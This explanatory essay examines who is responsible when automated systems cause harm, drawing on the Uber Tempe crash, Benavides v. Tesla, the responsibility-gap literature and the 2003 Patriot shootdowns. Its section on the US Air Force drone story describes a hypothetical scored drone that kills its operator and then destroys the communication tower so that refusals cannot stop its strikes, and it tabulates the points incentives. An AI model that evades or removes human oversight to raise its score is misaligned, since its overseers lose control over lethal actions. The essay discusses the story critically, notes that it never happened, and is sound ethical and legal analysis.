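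- Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing

The investigators traced Uber's failings to its safety culture, the shared attitudes and practices that determine how an organisation handles risk. The self-driving division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations managed safety as an extra duty and had no experience in safety management. Cameras in Uber's cars recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, the company had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy in the 11 months to February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash.

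Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, objected to calling the event an accident because it was "predictable and avoidable". That description applies to Uber at least as much as to Vasquez. Uber had caught 18 drivers using phones, mostly without looking for them, so it had good reason to expect that others were doing the same.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the Tempe crash to illustrate how blame moves towards the person nearest a machine. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

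Elish, an anthropologist, developed the idea from older accidents. During the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. They had misjudged the water level because the control room had no direct gauge for it, and managers had left a recurring fault unrepaired for weeks. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic. The autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, and they failed to recover from a stall. News coverage focused on their mistakes, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

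Elish does not think every automated system has a moral crumple zone. She expects the operator to absorb blame when an accident gets immediate publicity and the machine has worked as designed. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press instead blamed the computer. Its technicians had no way of knowing that it had malfunctioned, and months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer by the time the public heard about the overdoses.

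The Tempe crash meets both conditions. Uber also gave Vasquez, its safety driver, a task that people do badly. Investigators found that humans are consistently "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures and get worse as the machine becomes more reliable. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Uber had removed the colleague who might have kept her alert, and its software gave no warning until 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react.

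The case against applying the idea to Vasquez is that she had far more control than it assumes. The operators at Three Mile Island had misleading instruments, but she only had to look through the windscreen and brake. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to prevent the crash. Uber had trained Vasquez for at least three weeks and forbidden her to use a phone while driving.

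Vasquez's inattention was also at least partly deliberate. Elish wrote before the final investigation and left open the possibility that Vasquez had been looking at Uber's tablet, as Vasquez told investigators. The tablet's records show that she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking towards where she had put her phone. At one point she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Complacency may explain why she thought this was safe, but she had put the phone there before the drive began.

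Vasquez was therefore blameworthy, and it would be wrong to treat her as an innocent scapegoat. Elish's idea is more useful for describing how punishment was distributed. Only Vasquez was prosecuted, although she controlled one car for one evening and Uber's managers decided how many people sat in every car, whether anyone checked the cameras and when the brakes worked. Investigators also criticized the technology, describing its flaws in detail, and Uber had to rebuild it. The result resembles the experiments in which people blamed a human driver more than an automated car when both had made mistakes.

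### A jury blames the driver and the manufacturer

A federal jury in Miami considered a similar combination of errors in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot can steer and control speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. According to the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The collision killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. As at Tempe, detection alone did not prevent the crash. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a case summary for law students, notes that Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two pedestrians.

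The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defectively designed and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. They said Tesla let people use the system on roads it was not intended for, did too little to keep them attentive, and encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla blamed McGee alone, pointing out that he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. The jury did not give reasons, but it evidently accepted that a driver's obvious carelessness did not excuse a manufacturer that could have guarded against it.

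### How percentages become money

Under a rule called comparative fault, the jury's percentages of fault determine how much each party owes. The Miami jury put the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, and Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share of these compensatory damages. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

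| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| McGee's share of the losses | 67% × $129 million | $86.4 million |
| Tesla's share of the losses | 33% × $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | Set separately by the jury | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | $42.6 million + $200 million | $242.6 million |

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, so the verdict did not make him pay the $86.4 million. Some legal systems would let the plaintiffs collect all $129 million in compensation from Tesla and leave Tesla to recover McGee's share from him. Under Florida's rule, each percentage point of blame shifted from Tesla to McGee saves Tesla $1.29 million in compensatory damages.

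Uber would have gained much less by blaming Vasquez in a civil trial, because she was its employee. Arizona also divides damages by fault, but vicarious liability would usually have made Uber pay her share as well as its own. In a hypothetical case, if a jury had put the Herzberg family's loss at $10 million and assigned 20% of the fault to Herzberg, 40% to Vasquez and 40% to Uber's own decisions, the award would have fallen by $2 million for Herzberg's share. Uber would have owed the remaining $8 million, including $4 million for Vasquez's share. A civil court could therefore have held Uber responsible for the conduct that the criminal case blamed on Vasquez.

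### The appeal over the punitive damages

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict against Tesla in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. One brief argues that the verdict would create a new duty for carmakers to install features that are not standard in the industry, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) page. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

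The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026). They argue that excessive awards discourage useful innovation and that the trial court should have applied a three-to-one cap in Florida law. The effect of the cap depends on which compensatory figure the court uses. If it uses Tesla's share, the cap would be about $128 million, and Tesla's total bill would fall to roughly $170 million. If it uses the plaintiffs' full losses, the cap would be $387 million, and the $200 million punitive award would stand.

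The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, makes a more basic objection in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), arguing that the award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible and Tesla did nothing reprehensible. But the driver's larger share of fault for one crash does not rule out punitive damages, which depend on how badly the defendant itself behaved. A manufacturer that knowingly left a danger in thousands of cars could deserve punishment even if each crash also required a careless driver. Whether Tesla's conduct was that bad is a separate question, and far more money depends on it than on the division of fault, because punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes.

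## The killer robot argument that nobody can be blamed

The Miami jury divided the blame for Naibel Benavides Leon's death between the driver and Tesla because it found both at fault. Some philosophers argue that machines that learn will also cause harm that is nobody's fault. If they are right, investigators could establish every fact about a badly specified objective and still find no one to blame. The best-known version of the argument is about weapons, but the first examples were lifts, a toy dog and a Mars rover.

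### Machines that keep changing after the sale

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the ordinary rule for machines, which holds the operator responsible for the results if the machine behaves as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer responsible if it doesn't. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Matthias thinks this rule is fair because it holds responsible whoever had control. The operating manual tells users what the machine will do, so they can decide what happens.

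The rule fails for learning machines because their makers can't write such a manual. A programmer who writes every instruction can inspect the program and correct any mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its developer can only test it and watch how it behaves. If the system keeps learning in use, old tests stop being reliable, and it has to make mistakes to improve. Matthias imagines a lift system that learns the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, costing the company a lot of money. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible average, but couldn't have predicted that particular wait. Matthias concludes that blaming the manufacturer would be unjust. He expects the gap to widen because he thinks society will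 not give up such machines.

Another of his examples comes close to a misspecified objective. An imagined successor to Sony's robot dog AIBO adjusts its walk to improve its overall performance. It discovers that galloping saves battery power, gallops around the flat and injures a small child. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer, the parents or nobody is responsible. The manufacturer could not have known when the robot would start to gallop or whom it would hit. But it chose a measure of performance that rewarded saving power, and it could have expected the robot to adopt whatever movements scored well. The manufacturer could also have limited the robot's speed indoors without predicting that it would gallop.

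### Sparrow's argument, premise by premise

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied similar reasoning to war, while the US Army was planning what journalists called a robot army. He was concerned with future weapons that would choose targets for reasons of their own and revise those reasons through experience, unlike a missile that steers itself to a target someone has chosen. Suppose an aircraft controlled by such a system bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. It has not made a targeting error or misread its orders. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

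Sparrow's argument runs as follows:

1. Fighting a just war requires that people can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. When a highly autonomous weapon commits an atrocity, the candidates are the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine.
3. Holding the programmer or the officer responsible would be unfair, and holding the machine responsible is impossible.
4. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

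Sparrow gives two reasons for the opening premise. The first is respect, because an army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The second is practical, since courts can't prosecute war crimes if nobody is responsible for them, and armies would then behave worse. He accepts that any war will include some accidental deaths for which nobody is to blame, but he rules out weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He suggests that anti-personnel mines are wrong partly for this reason.

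Sparrow holds careless programmers responsible for the results, but gives careful ones two defences. They may have warned the armed forces that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle accepts that risk. More importantly, a weapon that learns may make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

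Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they would for an artillery shell that lands off target. Sparrow thinks the comparison fails once a weapon picks its own targets. The officer's orders influence the choice but do not determine it, so the officer might go to prison for a decision the machine made.

The last candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that being responsible means being a fit target for punishment, and that punishment must make the offender suffer. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it would count as punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy, and to remorse if it turned out to be innocent. A robot like that would be a moral person. Its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, so sending it to war would defeat the purpose of building it.

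Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions to escape their commanders' control but are too young to be responsible for what they do. The comparison also exposes a weakness in his claim that nobody else can be responsible for what an agent does autonomously. Most people would blame an adult who gave a ten-year-old a rifle and sent him into a village, and they would blame the adult for the deaths as well as the recruitment. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a direct reply to Sparrow, argues that his argument rests on an incoherent assumption and that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle.

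Sparrow later became more cautious. In *Robots and respect*, he provisionally concluded that none of the criticisms he had surveyed ruled out every use of autonomous weapons, and he looked for a stronger objection in the respect that soldiers owe their enemies.

### A drone that scored points for kills

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone in a simulation. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was...* (2023) reproduces his account. The drone earned points for finding and destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator gave the final permission. When the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator. Its trainers then took away points for this, so it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

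None of this happened, even in simulation. Hamilton soon said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment from outside the military, and the Air Force denied running any such test. Full Fact could not find out where the thought experiment came from (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators*, 2023). The story is therefore no evidence of how real drones behave. But we can work out what the scoring would encourage, so the story is still a fair test of Sparrow's reasoning, which also depends on an invented case.

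Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator would approve strikes on six of them. Suppose also, as the story seems to require, that the drone can fire at will once no refusal can reach it, and that any attack on the operator or the tower comes at the start of the mission. The table compares three sets of rules.

| What the drone does | Points for every site destroyed | Same, minus 50 for killing the operator | Points only for approved strikes |
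|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Kills the operator, then destroys all ten sites | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Destroys the tower, then destroys all ten sites | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Under the original rules, a drone that kills the operator gains the 40 points it would have lost to refusals. A penalty above 40 points would make this a net loss, but no penalty for killing the operator would change the score for destroying the tower. Awarding points only for approved strikes removes the incentive for both attacks, but a drone could still collect more approvals by reporting harmless buildings as missile sites.

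The design has faults beyond the scoring. The War Zone asks why anyone would deduct points for attacking friendly forces instead of making such attacks impossible. A sensible permission system would also keep the weapon locked until approval arrived, so the drone would gain nothing by cutting the link.

### Whether the programmer's excuse survives

Sparrow excuses programmers for choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. The people who scored Hamilton's drone may not have predicted the attack on the operator, but they encouraged it with the points they set. Sparrow also says that a fully autonomous agent acts for ends it has in some sense chosen, unlike an agent whose actions serve the ends of others. The drone's only end is a score that someone else devised. By Sparrow's definition it is not fully autonomous, however inventive its methods, so its autonomy can't excuse whoever wrote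 the scoring.

Hamilton's correction of the story makes it hard for the specifier to plead ignorance. He said the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. If he was right, a competent specifier should have seen it too. The trainers had also watched the drone kill the operator before it attacked the tower. They could treat this as a lesson in a simulator, as OpenAI did with its boat, but sending the drone on a real mission after blocking only that method would be reckless.

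Warning the customer would not leave a gap in responsibility either. If the manufacturer had told the Air Force that the drone might attack anyone who withheld permission, an officer who flew it anyway would accept a known risk, much as a gunner does.

Sparrow's excuse gets stronger as developers write down less of the objective. They could ask officers to rate recordings of missions, train one program to predict the ratings, and then train the drone to raise the predicted rating. Nobody would have written a rule about missile sites or operators, but the developers would still have chosen the officers, the recordings and the questions. If no recording showed a severed radio link, they would have left something out of the objective, just as if they had forgotten a term in a formula.

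The excuse is much stronger when the reward is sound and the machine learns the wrong goal from it. Suppose the drone earns points only for approved strikes, but every radio silence in training happened to end in an approval. The drone might learn to treat silence as permission. If an enemy later jams the signal, it could bomb a column of surrendering soldiers whom the operator is trying to spare. Nobody encouraged that attack, and perhaps nobody predicted it. The drone didn't choose its own ends, since its goal came from an accident in the training data, but the developers may have lacked the knowledge that blame requires.

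Whether the developers should have known about the flaw depends on how they tested the drone. Jamming is an obvious thing to test in a military drone, so the developers in this example were probably careless. A team that ran every test a competent engineer would think of, and still missed the flaw, would not be to blame. The officer might not be to blame either, if the risk was reasonable.

Such cases are possible, but they don't establish Sparrow's conclusion. He accepts that a just war can include some blameless deaths, so he needs to show that such deaths would be typical of autonomous weapons. He also needs to show that the machine's choice is the only thing an officer could be blamed for. But an officer who knowingly takes an excessive risk can be blamed for taking it, even though the officer didn't pick the victims.

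### Looking harder for a careless person

Many philosophers think we can nearly always find someone to blame if we look properly. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023), in *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, quote Johannes Himmelreich's definition, on which a responsibility gap occurs when something that can act but can't be responsible does something, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a normal person would have been fully responsible for doing the same. Himmelreich and others argue that in many supposed gaps someone did have enough control to be responsible. Daniel Tigard denies that the problem exists. Peter Königs accepts that gaps could arise, but only where the harm isn't due to carelessness or malice, and he expects few such cases.

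These philosophers can trace responsibility back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is still responsible because they chose to drink and drive. Similarly, a developer who can't control a trained system may be responsible for how it was trained and released. This reply works well for misspecified objectives, because somebody usually chose the proxy and somebody could have compared it with its purpose. It applies to Hamilton's drone, the galloping robot and probably the hospital algorithm.

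Tracing blame back to an earlier decision works less well when that decision was innocent. Drinking before driving is already wrong, but releasing a carefully tested product is not, so tracing a harm back to the release identifies its cause without identifying anyone to blame.

Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects to Königs on broader grounds. He argues that nobody can foresee or limit what a truly autonomous robot does, so even a well-meaning company would have no say in its actions. If such a robot murdered people, he says, it would make no difference whether Disney or the Taliban had built it. But Champagne uses "autonomous" in a strict sense that resembles free will, and he acknowledges that nobody has yet built such a robot. The behaviour of existing systems depends heavily on their makers. Anthropic, for example, reduced a model's other misconduct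 just by changing how it described the exploits in training.

### Answering for harm without being at fault

Other philosophers accept that nobody may be blameworthy but argue that people can still be responsible. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, begins with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver has done nothing wrong, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and said that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener says that the driver owes the family an answer. In Kiener's view, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. The answer may be only an acknowledgement that the driver did his best and failed.

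By this test, an AI accident leaves many people answerable. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes misclassifies a brief gap in fog as good visibility. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. The car accelerates in fog, skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Both people are answerable, and neither is excused by the other's part in the crash, because a person's responsibility does not shrink when others share it.

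Kiener's reply fits badly specified objectives well because he requires people to explain why they acted as they did, not just describe what happened. UnitedHealth's statement that its model predicted cost as designed would therefore be insufficient, since the company would also have to explain why it chose to predict cost.

The obvious objection is that a company that owes only an explanation has little reason to spend money on testing. Kiener responds by asking what blame would add once society had a fair practice of demanding answers, and he allows blame wherever an inquiry reveals fault. He also admits that there may be too many contributors to question them all, and that picking a few would be arbitrary. He suggests that someone can volunteer to take responsibility, but a developer with expensive lawyers may choose not to.

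Kiener's view would satisfy only part of Sparrow's demand on behalf of the dead soldiers' relatives. The relatives could face the developers and the officer and hear them explain their own decisions. But if the machine's goal was an accident of training, nobody could give a reason why it killed those particular men, and a court would still have no one to convict.

Goetze's *Mind the Gap* (2022) bases a similar duty on the tie between designers and what they make. When a child angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin, we expect the parents to apologise and help clean up, even though they didn't do it. Goetze calls this tie moral entanglement, because it is unclear where the parents' influence ends and the child's own agency begins. Developers are entangled with their systems in the same way, even when they use machine learning, because they choose the training data, create the reward function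 and decide when training is complete. After a harm, they ought to apologise, offer compensation where possible, explain what happened and change the system. In some cases they should give up military contracts altogether.

Goetze's account connects designers to learned behaviour they could not have predicted, so it is useful for the drone that treated silence as permission. But the strength of the duty depends on how important the connection is to a person's identity, so an engineer who cares deeply about the work would owe more than a colleague who did the same job for the salary. The account could also understate the blame a careless specifier deserves. Goetze is willing to grant that no human is to blame when autonomous systems cause harm, but that concession is unnecessary for Hamilton's drone.

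### Holding the organisation responsible

A company may know and control things that no single employee does. One team picks the objective, another sees the test results and a third decides when to release the product, so each employee can plausibly say that someone else had the relevant knowledge. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organisations are agents in their own right, with procedures for forming judgements and acting on them. Such an organisation can be responsible for a harm even if the blame its members deserve doesn't fully account for it. List also considers whether AI systems might one day be responsible themselves. Where they can't be, he would require someone to accept strict liability for a system before it goes on sale.

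Matthias has moved in this direction too. He told The Irish Times in 2023 that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

This is hard to reconcile with Sparrow's test for responsibility. Neither a company nor a drone can suffer, so if responsibility requires suffering, the test rules out both. Himmelreich likewise includes groups among the agents that can act but can't be responsible. A defender of corporate responsibility has to say that suffering isn't essential, and can make a reasonable case for this. Unlike Hamilton's drone, a company can understand criticism through its staff, pay its victims and change its procedures, and its owners lose money when it does wrong.

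*When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* describes a case that even this defence does not resolve, in which several people each build part of an AI product in a garage without forming an organisation. None of them is careless enough to be responsible for all the harm, and there is no company to take responsibility for the rest. The same could happen when one group releases a model, a stranger retrains it and someone else connects it to a machine. A law can require one of them to pay, but that does not show that any of them deserves blame.

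### The wish to punish

The philosopher John Danaher has a different worry, which he calls the retribution gap. As *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) explains it, the public looks to the law to manage its desire to see wrongdoers punished. If machines cause serious harm and nobody is a fitting target for punishment, the law can't satisfy that desire, and people may lose trust in it. The worry depends only on people continuing to want retribution, not on whether retribution is right.

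Steven Kraaijeveld argues that our retributive intuitions don't deserve our trust. This common response misses the point, because people can be moved by intuitions that philosophers have discredited, and Gogoshin also doubts that it answers Danaher. Königs has a better reply, which is that the law can impose sanctions to prevent future harm, and these may satisfy the public without any retribution. Psychologists, rather than philosophers, would have to find out whether they do.

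The experiments on blame give Danaher some support. Participants in the bank experiments put much of the blame on the AI, which no court can punish, but they blamed a careless developer even more. When an objective is badly specified, there is usually a person who specified it and can be blamed, so the wish to punish someone can be met. The greater danger may be that people will want to punish the nearest employee before anyone has found out who chose the objective.

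### Gaps that might be worth having

Munch, Mainz and Bjerring argue that a responsibility gap can be good. They imagine a government that must choose between human officials and an AI system to decide who receives financial aid. Both would be equally accurate and make the same kinds of mistakes. An official who wrongly refused someone would be responsible for a wrong and might suffer guilt, blame or dismissal. If the AI made the same mistake, the applicant would be no worse off, and no official would bear that burden.

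Munch and colleagues also think that responsibility for wrongdoing is bad for a person even when nothing follows from it. Suppose your daughter Anna has been in a fight with Dora, and one of them attacked the other without justification. You would hope Anna wasn't the attacker, even if the camera footage was corrupted, neither girl could remember the fight and nobody would ever find out. They conclude that the government has one reason to prefer the machine, though other reasons may well outweigh it.

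Champagne rejects the idea of a harmless responsibility gap. He argues that such a gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity that bothers nobody isn't a calamity. This argument works against someone who says gaps don't matter at all, but Munch and colleagues need only say that a gap can be bad in one way and good in another.

A more damaging objection is that the government chose to use the machine. If it did so to ensure that nobody would be responsible, it seems responsible for that, and the responsibility gap closes. Munch and colleagues set aside whether anyone can create a gap deliberately. Their argument also assumes that delegation doesn't change the decisions people make. The die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues suggest that it does, because people cheated far more when they could leave the details to a machine. Delegation can protect dishonest officials as well as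 spare conscientious ones from guilt.

When a responsibility gap remains, *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* proposes conditions under which someone should step in. The gap must threaten more than trivial harm and be either unavoidable or worth permitting. Someone must be able to address the harm in a way that serves a purpose of responsibility, such as compensation or apology. There must also be a reason to call on a particular person, and no other way to achieve the same end.

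Hamilton's drone fails these conditions because the danger was avoidable, and the right response is to change the scoring before anyone flies the drone. A better candidate is a lung cancer program that Matthias described in 2004, intended for places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. They controlled that choice and had good reasons for it, so they are not to blame when a healthy patient gets a frightening diagnosis. The patient still needs a second test, and if public insurance doesn't cover it, the company that sells the program could reasonably pay.

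## Patriot missiles in 2003 and military responsibility

Sparrow was writing about weapons that did not yet exist, but armed forces had already had to decide who was responsible when a weapon selected the wrong target under its own criteria. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews using the Patriot air defence system shot down two aircraft from their own side that the system had identified as incoming missiles, killing three airmen. Engineers had written the Patriot's rules for recognising a missile, much as Uber's engineers wrote the rules for braking. Because the system had not learned these rules from experience, investigators could examine them and say what was wrong with them.

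### A Tornado that flew like a missile

A Patriot battery tracks objects with a radar and fires interceptors at those it treats as threats. In Iraq, the batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, notes that they had no assigned role against aircraft. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

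The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first shootdown. At 2.48 am local time on 23 March, a Tornado returning from Iraq was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot's computer compared flight paths with its criteria for anti-radiation missiles. Those criteria were very broad because they covered the many models available around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

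A second check, identification friend or foe (IFF), should have saved the aircraft. IFF is a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer the encrypted query, most likely because a power failure had disabled its IFF equipment without triggering a cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the Patriot battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was flying nearby.

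The crew had about a minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had focused the training on generic threats instead of false alarms. They fired, and the missile killed both men on board the Tornado. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The Patriot system treated an object as a missile if it flew like one and failed to answer an identification query. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had malfunctioned, but the Patriot's computer had applied its criteria as written. The inquiry board thought those criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

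### Criteria for a different war

The Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, in which a crew has no time to examine each target. But the Defense Science Board counted only nine ballistic missile engagements in 30 days in Iraq, compared with some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft.

With so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles, even a very rare error was dangerous. The crews mistakenly shot down two aircraft, which is a tiny proportion of all flights:

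2 / 41,000 ≈ 0.005%, or about one flight in 20,000

But as a proportion of the nine missiles and two aircraft that the crews engaged, it is large:

2 / (9 + 2) ≈ 18%

If the same error rate had applied in a war with 500 incoming missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, the crews could have expected 0.05 mistaken shootdowns. Nearly everything they fired at would have been hostile, so telling them to trust the system would have been good advice.

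On 2 April, ten days after the Tornado was shot down, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, so tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles alone wouldn't have saved him. One badly defined category was only part of why the automatic system was poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft.

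### Whom the inquiries held responsible

The British board listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, including the Patriot's criteria, its rules of engagement, the Patriot crew's training, the missing codes, the aircraft's faulty IFF and the routes planners had chosen for returning aircraft. It found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes a senior defence source who attributed the deaths of the two airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams, to "human intervention and technical failure".

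US Central Command, which ran the war, emphasised the fault in the British aircraft. It found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and no one faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew therefore did not become a moral crumple zone, even though they were nearest the weapon.

The Defense Science Board blamed the encrypted IFF, the poor sharing of information between air defence systems, and the Patriot's reliance on automation, but named no individual. It recommended giving operators more control through new software, displays and training. Its most damaging finding for the Defense Department was that the IFF's poor performance was no surprise, because it had shown up in many training exercises. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had mustered the support to fix it. The department therefore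 had the knowledge that blame requires, even if no one person had both the knowledge and the power to act on it.

It is less clear whether anyone was held accountable for White's death. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that the military took more than 20 months to release its findings because the head of Central Command had asked for a review of them. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten copy of a December 2004 news story, adds that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though the published summary gave no details. White's father, a former combat pilot, told reporters that he did not hold the soldiers responsible or want anyone punished.

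The US military does sometimes punish people for friendly fire. In 2002 Major Harry Schmidt, an F-16 pilot, bombed Canadian soldiers training near Kandahar, killing four. The Air Force found him guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and docked his pay. Schmidt had dropped the bomb after a controller told him to hold fire, whereas the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its rules and training. Military discipline handles rule-breaking fairly well but is much less useful when the rules themselves are at fault.

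### What a commander must know and fail to do

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, contains the best-known version. The United States has not joined the court, but customary international law includes a similar rule. Under Article 28, a prosecutor must show that forces committed a crime because the commander failed to control them properly, and must also prove three things about the commander:

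- **Control:** the commander had effective command and control, or authority and control, over those forces.
- **Knowledge:** the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing crimes or about to do so.
- **Failure:** the commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes, or to refer them to the proper authorities.

The phrase "should have known" makes the doctrine unusually demanding, because most serious crimes require more than carelessness. But courts also consider what a commander could realistically have done. In 2018 the court's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese commander whose troops had committed murder and rape in the Central African Republic, partly because they found that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulty of controlling troops in another country.

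The doctrine of command responsibility doesn't fit the Patriot cases because it depends on a subordinate's crime, and shooting down an ally by mistake is not a war crime. Even if the battery had hit an airliner, a crew that honestly believed it was firing at a missile would have lacked the intent required for the crime of attacking civilians, so its commander would have had no crime to prevent. If the computer had fired automatically, it could not have been the guilty subordinate, because a machine cannot commit a crime.

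A commander could still be responsible for their own decision. A commander who knew that the system mistook airliners for missiles, but left it in automatic mode near a busy air route, would have taken a grave risk with civilian lives. A military court might convict them of dereliction or manslaughter. To secure a war crime conviction, the prosecutor would have to prove the state of mind required for that offence.

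### Why the engineer is usually out of reach

The Rome Statute normally requires both intent and knowledge for a conviction. The accused must mean to do the act, and must either mean to cause its result or be aware that the result will follow in the ordinary course of events. Judges have generally read this to exclude people who merely knew of a risk. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for some unlawful attacks, but not ordinary negligence.

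An engineer who made the criteria for anti-radiation missiles too broad, years before the war, would have wanted to protect crews from missiles and had no particular aircraft in mind. A war crime must also be connected to an armed conflict, and there may have been none when the engineer set the criteria. The engineer might be accused of helping someone else commit a crime, but the Rome Statute generally requires that the help be given for that purpose, and in the Tornado case there was no crime to help with. Command responsibility doesn't apply either, because an engineer at a manufacturer has no control over soldiers.

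The engineer's legal position changes if they learn during the war that the criteria match airliners and hide the evidence so that the attacks can continue. But an engineer who only chose poor criteria may have been careless at most, and careless design is not a war crime.

American civil law also protects the manufacturer. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. Because the defence depends on meeting the specification, it protects a manufacturer best when the specification itself is at fault. Responsibility then moves to the government, but since 1950 American courts have generally barred claims against the government for injuries that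 service members suffer in the course of their duties, which would include White's death.

### When a state owes reparation

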